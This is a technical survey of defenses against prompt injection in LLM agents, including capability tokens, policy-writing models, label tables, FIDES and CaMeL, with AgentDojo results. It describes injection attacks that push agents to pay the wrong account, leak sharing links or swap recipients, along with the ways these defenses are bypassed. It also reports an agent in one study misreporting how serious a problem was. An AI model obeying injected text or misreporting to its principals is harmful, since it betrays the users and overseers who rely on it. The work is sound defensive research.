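If the agent needs a call that the first model left out, another isolated model reviews the call and may add a permission for it. Li and colleagues tested each part's contribution by removing it, using Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of attacks. Without the reviewer, the agent completed 35.8 percent of tasks under attack instead of 44.3 percent. Without the checks on argument values, the attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent.

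On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2 percent to zero. The agent completed 64.3 percent of ordinary tasks, 2.0 percentage points less than without ToolFence. In a sample of 200 cases, the average task took 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times as long as with no defense. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task, also stopped every AgentDojo attack but took 12.95 times as long.

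ToolFence did worse against long attacks that spread their instructions over several emails, files and calendar entries. With Qwen3-max, 29.4 percent of these succeeded, down from 76.3 percent without a defense. Such attacks can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

### What the origin of an argument can show

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to check each argument in a tool call separately. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page should determine the text of the email but not its recipient. A rule for the whole call has to either block the email or let the page determine the recipient.

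Their system, PACT, made no mistakes on test cases designed around this problem when the researchers gave it the origin of every value. When it had to work out the origins itself, it was right 77.4 percent of the time on 20 real tools. With the three strongest models tested on AgentDojo, PACT still stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 38.1 to 46.4 percent of their tasks.

A language model breaks the chain of origin labels that Rajani and colleagues relied on. It reads Ann's request and a stranger's email together, then writes a string with no origin label. *PACE* (2026) tracks values with identifiers, but these are lost when values pass through the model, so its guarantee covers only a narrow range of cases.

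Software can instead look for the same string in the sources. Suppose Ann writes, "Pay acct_7731, not acct_5520, which was my old plumber." Both numbers come from her, so a check like AgentCap's would accept either one. A misleading email could lead the model to choose the old account without supplying any number. This resembles the implicit designation that Rajani and colleagues described. ToolFence would prevent this if its first model had correctly tied the payment to `acct_7731`.

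Origin checks also cannot detect when somebody has deceived the user. In one set of tests, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord".

### Rules that change and permissions that last

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write rules about tools and their arguments, but the model can change the rules as the agent learns more. Suppose Ann asks an agent to summarize her email and send her the summary on Slack. The first rules might let the agent send a Slack message to anyone. Once the agent finds that her username is `ann`, the model narrows the rule to that recipient.

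An email might also persuade the model to add a rule for forwarding her inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A *solver*, a program that answers logical questions exactly, determines whether the new policy would allow any additional calls. If it would, the policy needs approval.

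On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically in that test, so the result is evidence that the model wrote good rules, not that the solver helped. When a person reviewed the initial rules and the expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

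Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on their own AgentDojo cases and found that it stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap. But agents completed 68.0 percent of ordinary tasks with Progent and 78.4 percent with AgentCap, because the model that wrote Progent's policies often limited arguments to values it had predicted. Some of this difference is due to automation, since people wrote AgentCap's policies for the benchmark.

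AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. In Sharma and Grossman's design, each application supplies a *permission function*, which uses a call's arguments to determine what permissions the call needs. For example, a request for calendar events from January 1 to 31 needs permission to read January's events. The same permission applies when an agent uses the calendar through a web browser, where AC4A covers the parts of the page that the agent isn't allowed to see.

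AC4A's permissions last until the user removes them. If Ann lets the agent change one of Tuesday's meetings, the agent could later use that permission to delete another. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game and a flight booking but did not measure how often it stops attacks.

### The account number is still only a name

The two-question test gives these answers for Ann's payment:

| Request | Chosen authority (D)? | Designation carries authority (A)? |
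|---|---|---|
| Model's call to AgentCap | No | No |
| AgentCap's call to its gateway, with the token | Yes | No |
| Model's call to ToolFence | No | No |

AgentCap's token makes the authority explicit for that call, like an SPKI certificate, but `acct_7731` is still only a name after the policy engine approves it.

ToolFence's permission does specify the account, which brings it closer to a handle. But the model writes an account number instead of presenting the permission, and the monitor looks for a permission that fits, much like a compiler that tries each of its certificates in turn. Suppose Ann wants the agent to pay the plumber now and the electrician only if the lights work. If the model writes the electrician's account number in place of the plumber's, the monitor may find the electrician's permission and let the payment through.

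### Who writes the policy

Experts can write policies by hand, but they make mistakes. AgentCap includes a checker that looks for contradictions. In a sample customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. Mistakes that allow too much are more dangerous. AC4A's sample function for a calendar sorts calls by words in the tool's name, such as "add" and "edit", and treats a call as a read if the name contains none of these words. A tool called `delete_event` would therefore need only permission to read.

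Although users know what they want, general rules may not help them get it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided on each action separately, and 14.5 points fewer than an automated reviewer.

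The rules were rarely too permissive. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions this group let through, people had approved 133.

Models can write policies quickly, but the policies need checking. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a model to turn 372 written rules into code. With a single prompt, 15.3 percent of the policies passed all the tests. A process that split up each rule and tested the code raised this to 50.3 percent. The model often dropped a condition such as "for their team", which leaves a policy that runs without errors but allows too much.

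Asking a model to write the limits on a model is also somewhat circular. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that unless someone validates the model's translation, the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be correct, however strictly other software enforces it. ToolFence and Progent reduce the problem by writing the first policy before any attacker's text arrives, so attackers can't influence it, but the model can still misunderstand Ann. Progent's solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but it can't prove that either policy is what she wanted.

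The first model may also lack the information it needs to write a narrow rule. Ann's request to delete the old test database does not contain the database's name, so ToolFence's first model would probably have to allow any name that the database server lists, including `shop_live`.

### Harm within a valid grant

Even a well-written policy allows some harmful calls. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no more authority than the task itself, such as a hotel listing written to make the agent book that hotel instead of a better one. No rule about booking tools can prevent this if the user left the choice of hotel to the agent. Tool arguments that contain free text pose a similar problem. An agent that emails a summary of a web page has to include content from that page, and a check on the recipient doesn't catch false statements in the summary.

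*CreepScope* (2026) notes that a policy can contain exactly the permissions a task needs but still make them available before their first use and after their last. AgentCap's 30-second tokens shorten this extra time, and ToolFence's stages can delay a permission until the agent needs it.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied agents that compete with one another. Limits on resources contained the harm when an agent accessed something outside its task, but they did not stop an agent from misreporting how serious a problem was. The agent had permission to file the report, and a monitor that checked only which resource the agent used had no access to the fact that would have exposed the lie.

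## Giving models handles instead of names

AgentCap and ToolFence let a model write any account number and then decide whether to accept it. Under the maxim "no designation without authority", the model could refer only to accounts it was allowed to use. This is hard to arrange for a language model because it reads and writes only text, which can spell out any path, address or account number.

### Why a secret string is not enough

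A designer could try making the text itself a secret. Many websites do this with sharing links, which contain a random code too long to guess and open a document for anyone who has the link. The link both identifies the document and permits access to it, so a model that receives one holds something like a capability.

Miller and colleagues call systems built this way *password capability systems* and give the operating system Amoeba as an example. Most other capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, and this separation defeated Boebert's attack. A model's *context*, the text it works from, has no such separation. The secret link sits next to Ann's request and a stranger's email. If the email asks for every link in the conversation and the model obeys, the stranger gets the document. The model could also leak the link by accident, for instance by copying it into a summary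 or a web search.

A leaked secret does less harm if only one holder can use it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tie each AgentCap token to one agent and one session, so agents can exchange any text without passing on access. Keeping the secret out of the model's context is safer still.

### A table of labels

Unix programs refer to open files by small numbers that mean nothing outside the process's own descriptor table. An agent runtime can do the same for a model. Suppose Ann attaches a contract and a price list to her message and asks whether the prices match:

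1. The runtime opens both files with Ann's authority and stores the handles in a table that the model cannot edit.
2. It gives the model Ann's request and two labels, `file_1` and `file_2`, along with the files' titles.
3. The model writes `read_file(file="file_1")`.
4. The runtime finds `file_1` in the table and reads the contract through the stored handle.

| Label | What it leads to | Permitted operation |
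|---|---|---|
| `file_1` | The open contract | Read |
| `file_2` | The open price list | Read |

Now suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to read `/ann/taxes.pdf`. If the model passes that path as an argument, the call fails because the table has no entry for it. The same happens with `file_3`. When the model uses a label that is in the table, its request passes both parts of the two-question test, because the label both identifies the file and permits its use. The label doesn't need to be secret, since a stranger who learns it has no access to the table.

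*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prevent invalid labels. Software that already forces a model's tool calls into the right form can also rule out any label that isn't in the table.

With several agents, the table needs more columns. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each entry records who holds the authority, what it permits, which entry it came from, how many more times agents may pass it on, and whether someone has revoked it. The runtime refuses a call if the label is unknown or revoked, or if it belongs to another agent. Revoking an entry also revokes every entry derived from it, so Ann would not need a separate forwarder for each file.

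The table protects Ann only if the model has no other way to reach her files. If the agent also has a tool that runs shell commands under her account, the model can use it to read `/ann/taxes.pdf`, just as a Unix program with two open files can still call `open()` on a third.

The table also doesn't stop an instruction hidden in the contract from changing the model's answer, because the model has to read the contract to compare the prices.

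### Hiding text behind labels

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using labels to keep misleading text away from the model that makes decisions. His design, as Costa and colleagues describe it, uses two models. One plans the task and calls tools but receives labels in place of untrusted text. The other reads the text but has no tools, so instructions in the text cannot make it send or delete anything.

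Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, develops this idea. Suppose Ann asks for her three latest emails to be posted to Ben on Slack. The planning model writes two calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to="ben", message=#read_emails_0)
```

The runtime stores the untrusted parts of the emails under new labels, which this example reduces to one, `#read_emails_0`. It replaces the label with the text just before sending the message, so an instruction hidden in an email reaches Ben but not the planning model. If Ann wants a summary instead, the planner asks the model without tools to write one, and the runtime stores the result under another label. An email could still cause that model to write a misleading or empty summary.

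Some tasks depend on what the text contains. When Ann asks the agent to schedule a meeting only if an email requests one, the planner has to know whether any email does. FIDES can get a yes-or-no answer from the model that has no tools and show the planner only that answer, which leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions. The planner can also read the full text, but FIDES then treats the conversation as untrusted and refuses any later tool calls that would have serious consequences.

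Costa and colleagues tested these ideas with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after they corrected the benchmark's scoring errors by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Method | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules about untrusted text, no labels | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
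| Labels only, planner can never look | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES without its rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with its rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Labels stopped every attack without any further rules, as long as the planner could never see the content they stood for. Under that restriction, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and some of those successes came from lucky guesses or incomplete scoring. The complete FIDES was just as safe, and it completed more office and Slack tasks but slightly fewer travel and banking tasks.

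A stronger model considerably reduced the drop in task completion. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks instead of 41 percent. With the rules turned off, it came within 6.3 percentage points of an undefended agent on average. Both models are old, so the drop might be smaller with current ones.

FIDES also needs extra model calls, which take time and money, though Costa and colleagues had not tried to make it efficient. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES's rules prevent. GPT-4o also sometimes confused one label with another.

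Hiding text can also make an agent guess. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts but not the descriptions, and it changed the password because one amount was large. AgentDojo counted this as a success, but a large payment may be ordinary.

These results are good evidence for hiding untrusted text but weaker evidence for limiting an agent's access, because FIDES's labels refer to text that the runtime has already fetched. In the Slack example, `ben` is still a name, and the agent still needs a credential that would let it message other people.

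### CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it encounters any outside text. If Ann asks the agent to email Friday's meeting notes to the person who requested them, the program might be:

```python
notes = find_notes(day="Friday")
address = ask_reader("Who requested these notes?", notes)
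send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

Here `ask_reader` stands for a call to a second model that reads untrusted text. Special software runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before the last line runs, the software can check whether the person at `address` may read `notes`. An attacker's text might change the address but cannot add a fourth line to the program.

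The CaMeL paper calls these tags "capabilities". They limit where a value may go, but don't give a program access to anything. As Li and colleagues point out, ToolFence uses the word differently, for a permission to make a particular kind of call.

CaMeL requires agents to write their programs in a restricted form of Python in which they cannot define functions. It was also much slower than ToolFence in Li and colleagues' tests. The program's output loses its tags once it becomes part of an ordinary conversation.

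### Handles in the programs that agents write

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a programming language to keep capabilities apart from data. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala, and a compiler checks them before they run. To read a file, an agent might write:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") { files =>
  files.access("report.txt").read()
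}
```

Inside the braces, `files` is a handle for the `/data` directory. The model can type anything there, but the compiler rejects code that would forge a handle or keep one after the closing brace. Unlike a sharing link, a handle can never be made just by typing the right characters.

The agent still selected the directory by writing its path. In another example from Odersky and colleagues, whoever sets up the agent opens a document database and an output file in advance, and the agent's programs refer to them as `docs` and `out`. These names work much like `file_1` and `file_2`.

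Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with CaMeL's published AgentDojo results. Each row covers 963 attempted attacks:

| System and model | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 53.8% | 1.4% | 52.8% | 48.6% |
| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 50.5% | 64.3% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | 1 | 81.4% | 74.3% | 62.5% | 68.6% |
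| TACIT, o4-mini-high | 1 | 52.9% | 68.6% | 59.0% | 47.6% |

The one attack that counted against TACIT did little harm, since the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel. CaMeL's travel score ranged from 1.4 to 74.3 percent depending on the model, so a secure design may still be nearly useless with a model that cannot work within it.

TACIT's agents performed about as well when they wrote programs as when they made ordinary tool calls. On customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with programs. On a set of programming problems, the one model tested solved 41.7 percent with programs and 43.3 percent with tool calls. The compiler rejected at most 8 percent of the customer-service programs on the first attempt, and the agents usually fixed them within one or two more attempts. But the compiler cannot detect when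 a program reads the wrong file in `/data`, and Odersky and colleagues do not claim to prevent such mistakes.

### Permission to use a resource for this task

An agent that works for months may accumulate handles that most of its tasks do not need. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) therefore allows an action only if the agent holds a capability for the resource and the action falls within a limit set for the current task. Suppose Ann's agent has a lasting capability to publish code, but today's task is only to summarize a report. If the report contains an instruction to publish something, the runtime refuses because the task does not include publishing. The limit cannot grant access that the agent lacks, and human approval cannot replace a missing capability.

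Agent libOS gives an agent a handle for each new object it creates. For outside services, the model can choose only from identifiers that the operator has registered, and it cannot supply its own web address or credential. But the model still names files by their paths within a workspace, and the runtime looks for a matching capability, which resembles an ordinary permission check more than a file descriptor.

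Long-running agents also need handles that, unlike Unix descriptors, survive a restart. Agent libOS can save an agent's state and start a copy from it later. The copy doesn't regain any access revoked in the meantime.

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks in which an agent tried both permitted and forbidden actions. Agent libOS allowed all 119 permitted actions and none of the forbidden ones. Two versions of simpler software, one that passed calls straight to the tools and one that asked for confirmation, each carried out 20 forbidden actions on the same tasks. Because the actions were scripted, these tasks test the runtime rather than a model's judgment. In 12 further runs with one real model, the agent completed every task safely, but that is too few runs to estimate how often it would fail. Zhang did not measure how much the checks slow an agent down.

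### Finding something that has no label yet

A label table works best when the user attaches everything the agent needs. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a particular file from a cloud drive. The agent has to search the drive and look at several files before it knows which one is right, so nobody can put that file in the table beforehand.

Ann could instead give the agent a label for one folder. The model would send a search term with that label, and the runtime would return matching files as `result_1`, `result_2` and so on. The search term is still a name, but it works only inside the folder, like a path given to `openat2()` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. A very general search could still add every file in the folder to the table. The runtime could limit the damage by making search results read-only and requiring a separate permission to send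 them.

The agent also needs the file names to choose among the results, and a stranger may have written those names. FIDES could hide them, but the planner might then have to choose with too little information.

### The sentence that comes before the first handle

When Ann clicks an attachment, she identifies the exact file. If she types "use the latest budget", software has to determine which file she means before it can create a label. When several files fit, it can pick the wrong one, and the label then reliably gives the agent access to that file instead of the one she meant.

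Labels still help because the agent has to interpret "the latest budget" only once. If twenty tool calls need the file, the agent can use `file_1` in all of them. The runtime can also show Ann the file's name and date before the agent starts. If the agent chooses the file before reading any outside text, that text cannot influence the choice.

### Choosing between valid labels

Suppose Ann attaches a contract for Sam and a salary list for her accountant, and asks the agent to send each to the right person. The agent needs labels for both files and both people. If it swaps the files, every label in its calls is still valid, but Sam receives the salary list. Random labels would not stop an attacker from causing the same mistake, because the attacker could write "send the other attachment instead" without knowing any labels.

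Clearer labels may reduce accidental swaps. FIDES includes the source of the text in each label, as in `#read_emails_0.subject`, to help the model tell the labels apart. Miller and colleagues suggest recording the purpose of each key when a program receives it. The runtime could also enforce that purpose by creating a label, `contract_for_sam`, that permits sending the contract only to Sam. The swap would then fail, but only if the runtime had correctly determined from Ann's request which file was for whom.

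### One label for a whole mailbox

A label called `mailbox_1` could let an agent read, send and delete everything in Ann's email. Like a handle to a whole disk, it would satisfy the maxim but protect her no better than the broad token it replaced.

The runtime can divide up the authority that a handle carries. If Ann wants a summary of Friday's email, an ordinary search program can hold the handle for the whole mailbox and give the model read-only labels for Friday's messages. *DelegateGuard* lets an agent pass on only part of what its own entry permits, so a second agent that helps with the summary could not gain the right to send. The search program still has authority over the whole mailbox, so a bug in it could expose other messages. But it contains no language model, so it would treat an instruction hidden in an email only as text to search.
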